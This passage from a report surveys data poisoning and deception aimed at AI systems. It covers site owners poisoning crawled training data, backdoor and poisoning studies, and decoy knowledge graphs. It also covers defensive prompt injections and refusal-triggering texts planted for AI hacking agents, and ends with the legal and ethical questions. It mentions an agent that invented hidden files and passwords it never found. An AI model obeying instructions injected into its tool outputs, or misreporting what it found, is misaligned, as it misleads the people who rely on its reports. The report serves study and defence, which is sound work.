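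Public code already contains flaws, too. *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025) found quality problems in about 5 per cent of the functions in public code collections. A model fine-tuned on the full collection performed about as well as one fine-tuned on a cleaned version.

*Model See, Model Do* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It looked at what code models write when their training data contained a bug, its fix, or both. In every case the models produced the buggy version much more often than the fix, and the tendency was strongest when the data contained only the bug. So models might well learn a consistent mistake about obscure software if there are few correct examples to outweigh it. Poison Fountain is poorly suited to teaching such a mistake because it generates a different page for every request. Unless its generator keeps making the same mistakes, the errors will vary and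 models are less likely to learn any one of them.

### From a web page to a model

Souly and colleagues put their poison directly into the training data, while a site owner has to get it there through a crawler and then a series of filters. Anthropic argues that this step limits attackers more than the number of documents does, because anyone who could guarantee that a single page would get in could make that page longer.

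In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that text an outsider posts in other people's comment sections ends up in training data. They simulated the process on archived pages and posted nothing on live sites. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities: that a page has a comment section, that the comment survives when software extracts the page's text, and that the page then passes the filters developers use to remove junk.

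0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13 per cent of attempts would succeed, so getting 250 documents into the data would take roughly 190,000 attempts. Automated posting could achieve that, though the figure comes from one set of filters and commercial labs' filters may be stricter. Poison Fountain's participants control their own pages, so the first probability doesn't apply to them. If the other two applied, about one in 25 of their crawled pages would reach the training data.

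Filters remove a lot of text without checking whether it is true. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's output through copies of four public filtering systems. Three of them kept 50.8, 13 and 0.1 per cent of its text. Much of the loss came from a rule requiring most words to contain a letter, which removed genuine technical documentation at an even higher rate. The fourth system, built for source code, kept 93.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95 per cent of ordinary code from GitHub, the main public code-sharing site. That system is designed for code from public repositories, so the result matters only if somebody uploads the poisoned code to one. Zhang and colleagues mention a tool that does this automatically.

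A developer could instead ask a language model to look for errors. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the checklist that their human judges had used. On a scale where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the humans ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the humans' agreement with one another was 0.92. Developers would probably do better to run the code, check whether the functions it calls exist and avoid sites that announce their participation. An AI company can also request as many poisoned pages as it likes and train a detector on them, as LightShed's makers did with Nightshade.

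Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, is a weaker obstacle. It works well against poisoners who reuse text. One blogger's home-made trap served a small stock of pages under many addresses, and its 179 archived copies contained only 55 distinct documents. All 14 of Poison Fountain's archived pages were different, so deduplication would have removed none of them. It also made no difference to how many comments survived in the study by Graf and colleagues.

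Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested whether several kinds of poison survive this. Only 1.2 per cent of the passages that paired a trigger with gibberish survived, so rewriting would have destroyed nearly all of the poison in the 250-document experiment. False claims in fluent English, such as that one company's products are better than another's, survived in 65.3 per cent of cases. Poison Fountain's fluent errors are probably closer to these false claims than to the gibberish.

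Poison that gets this far still has to survive later training on example answers and people's ratings, and there is conflicting evidence on whether it does. When Souly and colleagues applied a simplified version of this training to their German backdoors, the success rate fell below 30 per cent in GPT-3.5 Turbo and almost to zero in Pythia. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also found that clean preference training deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues gave their models false beliefs, and after fine-tuning the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15 per cent.

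*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reached the opposite result. The backdoor from one of its two poison designs survived several later stages of training on clean data in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, while the other design left a much weaker backdoor. Poison made up 0.1 per cent of the data, around 600 times its share in Souly and colleagues' largest model, which may explain some of the difference. The poisoned models performed as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so even this much poison did not further the campaign's goal of making models worse.

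The campaign could still make data more expensive to clean. On Hacker News, several commenters thought AI companies already spend so much on choosing their data that they would hardly notice the added expense. Others replied that fluent errors are hard to spot, and Zhang and colleagues' results support this. But as long as the poisoned share stays tiny, a company can ignore most bad pages without much harm to its models, and checking matters mainly as protection against deliberate backdoors.

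### Mazes that waste a crawler's time

Other site owners try to make crawling expensive with tarpits, which serve crawlers an endless series of generated pages, each linking to more. Nepenthes, released in January 2025, also sends its pages very slowly to keep the crawler waiting. It generates their text with a Markov chain, which picks each word according to which words tend to follow the previous ones in a sample text. The result looks like English for a few words at a time but makes no sense overall. Alden (2026), in *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine*, describes a similar tool, iocaine, as an attempt to make mass scraping uneconomic.

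Zhang and colleagues compared iocaine with an ordinary site of similar page size and number of links. Their crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In iocaine's maze, each request turned up more than four new addresses, and 5,053 were still unvisited when the researchers stopped after 1,500 requests. A crawler in such a maze stops only when it reaches a limit its owner has set, so a company can defend itself by capping the number of pages it takes from an unfamiliar site.

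Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, introduced a gentler version called AI Labyrinth in March 2025. It leads crawlers that ignore a site's rules through linked pages written in advance by an AI. The company filled these pages with true but irrelevant facts to avoid adding misinformation to the web. Human visitors cannot see the links, so anything that follows them is probably a bot, and Cloudflare can use that to recognise it elsewhere.

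An owner who uses a maze to waste crawlers' money also has to pay to generate and send its pages, which is why iocaine and Nepenthes use such cheap text. The IETF presentation described an invented company's website, built to attract crawlers, that served a billion requests in five months. The five busiest bots made more than three quarters of them, and the site handled about 1,500 requests a second at its peak.

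That text works poorly as poison, because only 0 to 6.7 per cent of the pages that Zhang and colleagues generated with these two tools survived the text filters. They found one Nepenthes page among the more than 443 million documents they searched in FineWeb, a widely used public training set. Filters don't reliably catch nonsense, though. When the researchers built their own maze with neatly formatted paragraphs, 91.9 per cent of its pages passed the FineWeb filters. Without a full stop at the end of each paragraph, only 16.4 per cent did.

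### False pages that chatbots repeat

Some striking stories about poisoned AI don't involve poisoned training. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* relays a journalist's account of spending 20 minutes writing a web page about the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs. The journalist invented a championship in South Dakota and ranked themselves first. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claims.

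Despite the title, training is an unlikely explanation, because companies don't collect and filter new pages and retrain a large model on them within a day. The chatbots almost certainly searched the web when someone asked the question and summarised the page they found. The false text reached the model as input during deployment, so by the definitions used here this is closer to an adversarial input than to data poisoning. The page only had to rank well in a search, which was easy because hardly any other pages covered the subject.

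People have also done this on subjects that many other web pages cover. Gray (2026) reported in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* that a Reddit group with 46,000 followers posts false first-person stories for AI systems to pick up. The search engine DuckDuckGo once showed users an AI summary saying that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

This method is much faster than poisoning a model's training data and needs far less text. It is also much easier to reverse, because the search company can drop the page from its results or rank it lower, and the next answer will be right without retraining. In the meantime, the page misleads the chatbot's users, who may have nothing to do with the company the page's author wanted to harm.

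## Traps inside one's own network: spoiled data for thieves and misleading text for AI intruders

A company that plants false material on its own computers has more control over who finds it than someone who poisons public web pages, because most strangers who reach it are there without permission. The company can fill a database with false facts that only it can remove, which makes a stolen copy nearly useless. It can also leave text that misleads AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, when they break into its network. Researchers report success rates above 90 per cent for both kinds of trap, though some of these figures overstate how well the traps work.

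### A database that needs a key

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entries, such as a film and its director or a drug and the gene it affects. A language model can look up facts there before answering a question. Good graphs are expensive to build. In *Making Theft Useless*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate of $5.71 per fact for Cyc, a project in which experts entered knowledge by hand.

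Their method, AURA, is meant to protect a graph after someone has stolen it by mixing false facts in with the true ones, which stay readable. A hidden watermark would not help if the thief used the copy on private computers, because the owner could not inspect the output. Encrypting the whole graph would keep the thief out, but the owner's own system would then have to decrypt large parts of it for every question.

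The program first looks for the smallest set of entries that touches every link in the graph. If *Titanic* is linked to its director, year and genre, choosing *Titanic* covers all three links. This is the minimum vertex cover problem, and solving it exactly takes much longer as the graph grows. The researchers' solver needed almost an hour for 150,000 entries and could not finish 180,000 in a reasonable time, so AURA uses a faster approximate method for larger graphs.

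AURA then generates candidate false facts for each chosen entry in two ways. A link-prediction model, a type normally used to predict missing facts, produces plausible but false links, for example that Martin Scorsese directed *Titanic*. A language model produces a different entry of the same type, and AURA copies the original's links onto it, so that James Cameron also becomes the director of a film called *Sinking of the Lusitania*. Standard checks caught about 4 per cent of the false facts when the researchers used both methods, but between a fifth and nearly a third when they used only one.

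To choose among the candidates, AURA answers a set of test questions with and without each one and measures how far the answers move:

score(c) = average over questions q of ‖ E(answer to q with c) − E(answer to q without c) ‖

Here c is the candidate and E turns an answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A high score means the false fact changes the model's answer. AURA keeps the highest-scoring candidate for each entry. Picking candidates at random instead spoiled 10 to 15 per cent fewer answers.

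Finally, AURA attaches an encrypted note to every entry and link, recording whether it is genuine. The owner's system collects everything relevant to a question, decrypts the notes and discards the false items before passing the rest to the language model. A thief cannot read the notes without the key. The encryption has to scramble the same note differently each time, because otherwise a thief could separate the genuine items from the false ones by comparing the scrambled notes.

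### What the thief gets

Wang and colleagues tested AURA on four graphs with four language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They counted only the questions that a system using the clean graph had answered correctly. With the spoiled graph and no key, the models got about 5 per cent of them right. With the key, every answer matched the one from the clean graph. Filtering added 1 to 3 per cent to the total response time on three graphs and 14 per cent on the largest, where an answer took 4.8 seconds instead of 4.2.

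The 5 per cent figure makes the thief's position sound worse than it is, because the researchers counted an answer as wrong if it mixed true and false facts. In one of their examples, the system gave a film's genres as drama and thriller when it used the clean graph, and added comedy when it used the spoiled one. On the film graph, 56.6 per cent of the wrong answers still contained the true fact. Another 24.7 per cent were entirely wrong, and in the remaining 18.7 per cent the model declined to answer. The share of all answers that contained the true fact was therefore:

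0.053 + 0.947 × 0.566 ≈ 0.59

About six in ten of the answers a thief got would contain the truth, usually alongside something false. That would ruin a service that has to give reliable answers, but a drug company's stolen research may still be useful to a rival with laboratories, which could treat each answer as a short list of leads to test. Wang and colleagues argue that anyone with enough experts to clean the graph could have built their own, but checking a suggested fact is often much cheaper than discovering it.

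They also describe the number of false facts as small, yet they added 252,145 false links to a film graph that had 134,741 true ones. The method adds so many because each false entry copies all the links of the original. The owner's answers stay perfect only because the system retrieves everything about an entry. If it kept only the ten best matches, most of them would sometimes be false, and few would remain after filtering.

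Cleaning the data did not help the thief much. Two standard methods of finding odd entries caught 4.1 and 3.3 per cent of the false links. A stronger method, which scores how plausible each link is, removed 19.8 per cent of them and raised the thief's accuracy to 17.7 per cent, even though the researchers had given it an unrealistic advantage by training it on the clean original.

The protection depends entirely on the key. Wang and colleagues assume that it stays secret, but one of their examples of theft is an engineer who took 14,000 files from Waymo, the self-driving car company, and an insider like that might be able to take the key too. A company that lost its key and had no clean backup would be left with only the spoiled data, like a thief without the key.

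AURA also does nothing against an authorised user who copies the graph by asking many questions, because that user receives clean answers. Wang and colleagues expect the volume of questions to reveal such a user. AI companies face a similar problem when rivals collect a chatbot's answers and train their own models on them. A company could in principle give suspected copiers spoiled answers. eDiscovery Today's *Data Poisoning* describes organisations that put small errors and traceable phrases into their published content, but it names none of them, and its list does not include spoiled answers to rivals. A company that gave spoiled answers would risk selling false information to a customer it had wrongly suspected.

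### Decoys that mislead an attacking agent

An AI agent that hacks computers runs a command, such as a scan, reads the result and uses it to choose the next command. The defender controls the machine under attack and so controls much of what the agent reads. Prompt injection works because language models do not reliably separate information from instructions, and a defender can exploit this weakness as easily as a criminal can.

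Defenders usually place such text in a honeypot, a decoy system. *Optional Traps*, a 2026 study of decoys, explains that any contact with a honeypot is suspicious because nobody has a legitimate reason to use one. Security teams used honeypots against human intruders long before AI agents existed.

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, one of the earliest tools of this kind for use against AI intruders. Mantis runs decoy services beside a computer's real ones, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins or a web login page with an obvious flaw. Once an agent breaks into a decoy, Mantis adds instructions to the reply, formatted so that they don't appear on a person's screen. The researchers found that agents followed the instructions more readily when these seemed to help with the attack.

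The instructions either lead the agent into a tarpit or set up a counterstrike. A tarpit works like the mazes for crawlers, but uses folders in a fake file system instead of web pages. Each folder can list thousands of others, which makes the agent's model read more text and raises the attacker's bill. A counterstrike gets the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's own computer.

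The researchers tested Mantis against three hacking agents running mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The targets were three practice machines from the training site Hack The Box. All were rated very easy, which made the defence harder because the agents could quickly find the real flaw. The researchers ran each combination ten times. Without Mantis, the agents usually broke in nine or ten times, and six times in the weakest cases. With Mantis, they succeeded in less than 3 per cent of runs, and Mantis met its objective in about 95 per cent.

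When Mantis failed, it was usually because the agent bungled its break-in at the fake web page and moved on to a real service. The tarpit result is also limited because a run counted as a success if the agent was still in the maze when the test ended, after at most 30 rounds. No agent turned back in the tests, but a real attacker could limit how long the agent explores, as a crawler's owner can.

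### False information instead of instructions

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025), presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, describes 15 techniques, only one of which needs prompt injection. Most of the others mislead the agent with false information. Cloaks make a real target look uninteresting, for example by misreporting which version of a program it runs. Honey consists of fake passwords and links that raise an alarm when used. Some of these contain special characters that a language model and a person copy differently, so the defender can tell which kind of intruder used them.

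Traps slow the agent down or stop it. One trap is a series of files, each with a note that the password is in the next one, and the last points back to the first. In one trial, an agent running on GPT-4o began to invent hidden files after three trips round such a loop and hidden passwords after eight. Another trap gives the agent many worthless leads. When the researchers added about 60 irrelevant tasks to an agent's to-do list, it picked the one obviously valuable task only about 20 per cent of the time, down from every time at the start.

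They tested the techniques one at a time on three agents and four models, and on average a planted item worked 55 to 68 per cent of the time, depending on the model. They then placed ten items on each of 11 practice machines and attacked each machine three times with PentestGPT, an agent running on GPT-4o. The agent never got in, so the paper reports a 100 per cent success rate for the defence. But on undefended machines, the agent completed the initial break-in in only 14 of 33 attempts, and it never did so on four of the machines. The drop from 14 break-ins to none is still a strong result, but it comes from one weak agent and a small number of runs.

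Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also tried presenting their false information as a prompt injection. This helped in a few cases but usually lowered the success rate, often because the model or its provider recognised the manipulation. They concluded that defenders should not rely on injection in the long run, and that false information would probably remain useful for longer.

### Do the results hold for newer models?

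Every model in the main tests of Mantis and *Cloak, Honey, Trap* dates from 2024. *Say Shibboleth*, a November 2026 paper on identifying the model behind an attack, notes that developers increasingly train models, and build the software around them, to resist prompt injection. Without a new test, there is no good reason to expect Mantis to repeat its 95 per cent result against a leading 2026 model.

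False information seems to have held up better. *Hacking the Hackers*, a white paper from July 2026 by the security firm Horizon3.ai, draws on a study that compared 10,962 decisions by 21 AI models with those of 47 human security testers. It found that deception still works on AI attackers, but for different reasons than on people. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, a paper from November 2026, reports the study's finding that agents keep acting on traps they say they have recognised. This suggests that a model which is better at spotting a trap may not be much better at avoiding it, though Horizon3.ai advises companies on defence and so has some commercial interest in the subject.

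A different approach uses the models' own safety training. In July 2026 the security company Tracebit published *Context Bombs*, which describes short texts that touch on a subject a model refuses to discuss. Tracebit hid one in a decoy password store. An agent that reads it often refuses to continue, or the model's provider cuts it off. The text doesn't need to persuade the agent to do anything, so training a model to ignore injected instructions may not protect it. But Tracebit found that adding ordinary injection techniques often made the text more effective.

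The company tested five leading models in a simulated corporate cloud account with about 300 resources and ten possible routes of attack. Across 152 runs, one planted text cut the share in which the agent gained full administrator access from 57 to 5 per cent. The share in which it completed any route fell from 91 to 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest attacker, gained administrator access in 93 per cent of runs without the text and in none with it. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, was the least affected, and still completed a route in 22 per cent of runs, down from 80. Texts about dangerous biology stopped the American models, while texts on politically sensitive subjects worked best on Chinese models accessed through Chinese providers.

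Tracebit, which sells decoys, kept only the minority of candidate texts that worked, so its figures may not hold for the next generation of models. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues had already included triggering a model's safeguards among their 15 techniques, although Tracebit believes it was the first to use such texts defensively. Tracebit has not tested models with their safety training removed, and it could not test Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because that model's safeguards stopped it from taking part in the simulated attack.

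The method's main weakness, which the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) points out in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, is that it works only on models with guardrails, and more attackers will run their own models without them. One reader of Schneier's blog predicted that attackers would notice their agents had stopped, check the logs and add a filter. That seems likely for careful attackers, but careless ones who use an unmodified commercial model may keep falling for the trick for some time.

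### Suspicious agents and isolated copies

An attacker can also warn an agent about traps. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tried this in several ways with GPT-4o. A prompt that described the defences cut the success rate of planted items from 84 to about 1 per cent, but the agent then also rejected 94 per cent of the harmless material it found, which made it useless as a hacker. The best compromise, a majority vote among several detectors, let 14 per cent of the traps through and rejected a quarter of the harmless material. A 14 per cent chance per trap adds up if an agent meets many. If the traps work independently, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is:

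1 − (1 − 0.1419)¹⁰ ≈ 0.78

An agent that recognises one trap will probably recognise similar ones, so the true figure is likely to be lower. Other models also handled the warning better than GPT-4o. Given the same kind of prompt, Llama 3.1 rejected 29 per cent of the harmless material and fell for 21 per cent of the traps.

Suspicion also hindered AI agents in newer tests. Cox (2026), in a Tracebit article also called *Context bombs*, reports that warning an agent about possible deception made it significantly less likely to do the worst damage. According to Tracebit's newsletter, OpenAI recommended decoy passwords at the Black Hat security conference because uncertainty slows an attacker down. It was discussing a breach by an AI agent that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The delay matters because, in Tracebit's earlier tests, the top models did something critical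 within 14 minutes on average, and decoys gave the defender about eight minutes' warning.

Several tools from 2026 don't depend on how the model reacts to a particular text. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, a language model reads an application's source code and plans a honeypot before the application goes online. Once the system identifies a visitor as an attacker, it sends all that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy, so even a successful attack doesn't harm the real application. *Say Shibboleth* describes two related tools. AgentSnare adds fake files and services based on what the agent has done so far, and AgentTrap gives fake replies that build on one another. Attackers can counter these tools too, since other researchers have built agents that skip any machine they suspect of being a honeypot. A company could then gain some protection just by making its real machines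 look like decoys.

### When a harmless agent reads the trap

Many companies now let AI agents maintain their systems, and these agents read the same logs, files and web pages as an intruder. Mantis reduces the risk of misleading them by sending its main instructions only after a visitor has broken into a decoy. Breaking into the fake web page takes a deliberate attack, so it is fairly good evidence of bad intent. Logging in to the fake file server is weaker evidence, because many public servers allow anonymous logins for downloads, and an AI assistant looking for a document might try one. Mantis can also hide hints in the greeting that a decoy sends to any program that connects to it.

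Ayzenshteyn and colleagues place false information in logs, settings and the source of web pages, where it is unlikely to mislead people. AI agents read those places closely, so a company's own maintenance agent might find a planted note claiming that a security flaw had been fixed and leave the real flaw open. The company would need to keep a list of its planted items and make sure that its own agents ignored them, but that list would be valuable to an intruder.

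Tracebit suggests choosing texts that stop only models the company doesn't use. It also argues that a harmless agent usually fetches only the password it needs, while an intruder goes through them all. Companies need both precautions because Tracebit first screened candidate texts on agents doing routine maintenance in a simulated account, so the texts it picked could stop an agent doing ordinary work.

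A maintenance agent that stops needlessly wastes some of its owner's time, but someone can restart it. Mantis's counterstrike could do much more harm if it hit an innocent visitor, because it would take over that person's computer. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledged the legal and ethical problems and ran their experiments only on isolated machines. *Say Shibboleth* classes the counterstrike as a form of hacking back and calls it unsuitable for general use.

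## Private poisoning and the law

Taking over an intruder's computer, as Mantis's counterstrike does, is the sort of act hacking laws exist to punish. The law is much less clear about a website owner who feeds false pages to a crawler. As of December 2026, no court in the US, the UK or the EU appears to have ruled on the question, and no official guidance seems to address it. Most hacking offences involve getting into someone else's computer, whereas here the crawler visits the owner's. But some offences cover damage done without a break-in, and of these the British one probably puts the owner at the greatest risk.

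Suppose the owner of a website about bicycle repair posts a robots.txt file, the standard file listing pages that crawlers should leave alone. An AI company's crawler ignores it. The owner's server detects the crawler and sends it pages with the wrong tightening figures for brake bolts, while human visitors still see the right ones. The company then trains a language model on the pages it collected.

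### United States: damage without access

The main U.S. federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030. Its best-known offence is obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. The bicycle site's owner has not accessed the company's computers, so this offence does not apply. Two of the Act's three offences of causing damage also require access, so they do not apply either.

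The third covers anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorisation. It does not require access. Nearly every computer connected to the internet counts as protected, and a web page is information. The site's owner could argue that the crawler caused the transmission by requesting the page, but the owner set up the server to send a false page.

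In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) applied the CFAA to eight kinds of attack on AI systems. They concluded that poisoning would probably fall under the transmission offence, because it impairs the model's integrity, while an adversarial input would not. However, they were considering users who send bad data to a company through its own feedback system, such as the internet trolls who taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages within a day. A site owner sends nothing until the company's crawler requests it, so the conclusion is less certain for site owners.

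The same paper predicted that the Supreme Court would read the access offence narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*, the case of a police officer who searched a police database to sell the information. The court did so in 2021, which greatly weakened the argument that breaking a website's terms of use is hacking. The ruling did not change the transmission offence.

The owner's case therefore depends mainly on damage, which the Act defines as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018), in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, thought this definition plausibly covered an experiment in which poisoned health data changed the doses of a tenth of patients by 359 per cent. They were less sure about systems with an open-ended purpose, because it is hard to say when such a system is damaged.

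A general chatbot is that kind of system, and one small site supplies a tiny share of its training data. The company might still show damage if the model gives the wrong figure for a rare type of brake. It could also argue that false pages impair its collection of data. The site's owner would reply that the company stored exactly what the server sent, and that nobody altered the data it already held.

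An owner can be at risk even if the poison doesn't work, because the Act also punishes attempts. Intent then matters most. Anyone who joins Poison Fountain, whose declared aim is to do damage, gives a prosecutor more evidence of intent than an owner who only wants crawlers to stay away. Changing what a crawler receives doesn't by itself show intent to do harm. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, a 2026 paper, for example, describes altering web content to work out which companies collected it, with no intent to harm a model.

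A first offence carries up to one year in prison, or up to ten if it causes one of several listed harms, such as losses of at least 5,000 dollars in a year. The company can also sue for compensation within two years if its losses reach that threshold. Losses include the cost of investigating and repairing the system, so a few days of engineers' time could be enough. The company would still have to prove that the owner intentionally caused damage.

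*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) notes that the Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 to decline cases of good-faith security research, but an owner who wants to spoil a model is not testing its security. The same report suggests that wire fraud charges could apply to AI attacks that cause financial losses even where the CFAA does not. Those charges would be a poor fit for the bicycle site, because wire fraud involves a scheme to get money or property and the site's owner isn't trying to get either.

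### United Kingdom: did the company consent?

Section 3 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to do an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, knowing that it is unauthorised and intending to impair a program or the reliability of data. Recklessness about causing such impairment is also enough. The prosecution does not have to show that anything was impaired, which makes this offence easier to prove than the American one. The maximum sentence is ten years.

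Authorisation is the hardest part of the case. Under the Act, a person is authorised to do something in relation to a computer if they are responsible for the computer and entitled to decide whether it may be done, or if they have consent from someone who is. The owner is responsible for the bicycle site's server and can put any figures on it. But sending those figures to the company is probably also an act in relation to the company's computers, which would require the company's consent.

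The AI company consented to something when its crawler requested the page. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), where a man had flooded his former employer with e-mails, the High Court held that a company which accepts e-mail does not consent to messages sent to disrupt its system. By the same reasoning, a company that requests web pages probably doesn't consent to pages designed to spoil its model. However, the employer in *Lennon* had not sought the e-mails, whereas the AI company's crawler took pages after the owner had asked it not to.

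An owner could strengthen this defence by stating on the site that crawlers which ignore the notice will receive altered pages. Atkinson (2025) argues in *Putting GenAI on Notice* that when a bot copies a site's terms of service, the company that runs it has actual notice of them, so the owner can enforce a ban on scraping as a contract. If so, the company would also have notice of the warning and would find it harder to deny accepting the risk, although no court appears to have tested this. The warning would also help the company avoid the poison, but an owner who only wants to be left out of training data should not mind that.

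The owner can commit the offence from Britain even if the company's computers are abroad. The Act also makes it an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, to supply a program believing that others are likely to use it for a section 3 offence. If feeding poison to crawlers is an offence, the developer of a service like Poison Fountain could be liable without running a poisoned website. The Act gives the company no right to sue, so any claim for compensation would have to rest on other law.

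### European Union: how serious is the interference?

The European Union's *Directive 2013/40/EU* sets minimum rules on attacks against information systems, which member states write into their own criminal law. Their duty to punish illegal access applies only where someone has infringed a security measure, which the bicycle site's owner has not done.

The directive's offence of data interference covers deleting, damaging, deteriorating, altering or suppressing data on a system. A Cyber Policy Portal document describes this as interference that impairs the data's integrity or availability. Adding a false page to a company's collection isn't clearly any of these. The offence of system interference includes inputting and transmitting data, but only if this seriously hinders or interrupts the system's functioning, and a chatbot that gives one wrong figure for a brake bolt still functions. Mazes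 that trap crawlers come closer to system interference, although a crawler with a page limit can escape them.

Both offences also require the owner to act "without right", so it again matters whether the company consented. Member states may leave minor cases unpunished or go further than the directive, so an owner in France or Poland would need to check the national criminal code.

### The owner's own claims

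The owner may have a good claim against the company too. Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright* (2026) still calls it an open question whether companies may train on copyrighted works without a licence. Ropes & Gray's *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026) says that collecting data for training is generally understood to involve the owner's exclusive right to copy the work. Copyright would cover the wording of the repair guides but not the bolt figures, because it doesn't protect facts. Most AI developers keep their training data secret, which makes copying hard to prove.

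The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the copyright owner has opted out by expressly reserving that use. The Council of the European Union had included this condition in a 2017 draft. Research organisations have a separate exception that owners can't opt out of. A commercial company that ignores a valid opt-out can't rely on the general exception and may be infringing copyright.

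American law also protects technical locks on copyrighted works. The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had broken such a lock by ignoring the publisher's robots.txt files. In *In re OpenAI*, the federal judge Sidney Stein (2025) rejected the argument on 15 December 2025, comparing the files to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass". According to *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* (Sookman, 2025), the publisher then tried to add a claim that OpenAI had deliberately reconfigured its crawler to ignore the files. Stein refused three days later because a crawler can read the pages without getting past anything. By that reasoning, Nightshade probably isn't a lock either, since anyone can open a poisoned picture.

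The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding*, thinks the ruling also casts a little doubt on using robots.txt to show that a crawler trespassed or broke the CFAA. Courts had already read the CFAA narrowly in cases about scraping public pages. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025) recounts that in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* an appeals court reaffirmed after *Van Buren* that the CFAA did not apply to a firm that collected pages against LinkedIn's wishes. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) notes that a later ruling allowed scraping by a program that was not logged in. A login page would therefore give the bicycle site's owner a stronger legal position than a notice does, though it would also put off readers.

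Ziff Davis kept some of its claims, including one that OpenAI had removed copyright information from its articles. A successful claim would entitle the copyright owner to compensation or a court order, but not give it a right to damage the company's model. It might, however, make a prosecutor less keen to charge the owner for doing so.

### If a cyclist follows the wrong advice

The chatbot could repeat the false figure, and a cyclist who relies on it could crash. The chatbot is most likely to repeat the figure if it looks up pages when someone asks a question, as with the invented hot-dog championship. The *Canary Tokens* paper warns that chatbots may keep using stored copies of pages that owners have taken down, so correcting the page might not prevent an accident.

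If the owner has committed the CFAA's transmission offence and recklessly causes serious bodily injury, the maximum sentence rises to 20 years, or to life if someone dies. The UK Act has a separate offence for unauthorised acts that directly or indirectly cause serious damage, or a significant risk of it. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment if that damage is injury or death.

It is harder to say whom the cyclist could sue. The CFAA lets people sue over violations that cause physical injury, but it defines damage and loss in terms of computers and data, and a broken arm doesn't fit those definitions well. In an ordinary negligence claim, the cyclist would have to show that the owner's page caused the answer, and many other pages could contain the same mistake. Causation would be easier to prove if the server had mistaken the cyclist for a crawler and sent the false page directly.

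The cyclist could also sue the AI company. Siva Kumar and colleagues (2018) discussed a similar case in which someone tricks a consumer drone's image recognition and the drone causes harm. They thought the outcome uncertain, because courts had no agreed standard for careful AI development and had generally not held software makers liable for attacks on their products.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to take appropriate measures to prevent, detect and deal with data poisoning. An ordinary chatbot would not usually count as high-risk. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, a guide for companies that buy AI, recommends that they keep records of where data came from, secure the right to audit suppliers and agree in contracts who pays if the system causes harm. It also warns that a company that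 checks its data badly may be liable for negligence.

A developer can break its duty to check data, and the person who corrupted the data may still have committed an offence. The EU's 2013 directive addresses both parties, requiring states to punish attackers and encouraging them to impose liability on organisations that have clearly failed to protect their systems.

### Is it justified even if it is illegal?

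Tanner and colleagues at Monash University argue that poisoning AI companies' data may be a legitimate form of resistance if governments allow those companies to violate people's privacy, copyright or working conditions. Their article in The Conversation, *In the face of rampant AI, is ‘data poisoning’ a new form of civil disobedience?* (2026), accepts that US or UK computer misuse laws may apply to poisoners. The philosopher John Rawls held that civil disobedience, though illegal by definition, can help keep a constitutional system stable. The article compares poisoning to the Montgomery bus boycott, and to workers who put salt in hotel sugar bowls or broke farm machinery.

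Rawls also thought that civil disobedience should be public and that participants should accept the legal consequences. Poisoning works best when nobody notices it, and Poison Fountain's organisers are anonymous. A site owner comes much closer to this standard by posting a warning, giving their name and serving altered pages only to crawlers that ignore the warning.

Tanner and colleagues themselves raise the most serious objection, which is that people trust AI systems too much, so a poisoned model may mislead the public that the poisoner wants to protect. TechRadar's *The poison AI movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* makes the same point. Since filters remove much of the poison, both the harm to users and the pressure on companies will often be small. But when poison gets through, the pressure on a company grows with the number of wrong answers its users receive. The bus boycott,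 by contrast, cost the bus company fares without making the buses less safe for the remaining riders.

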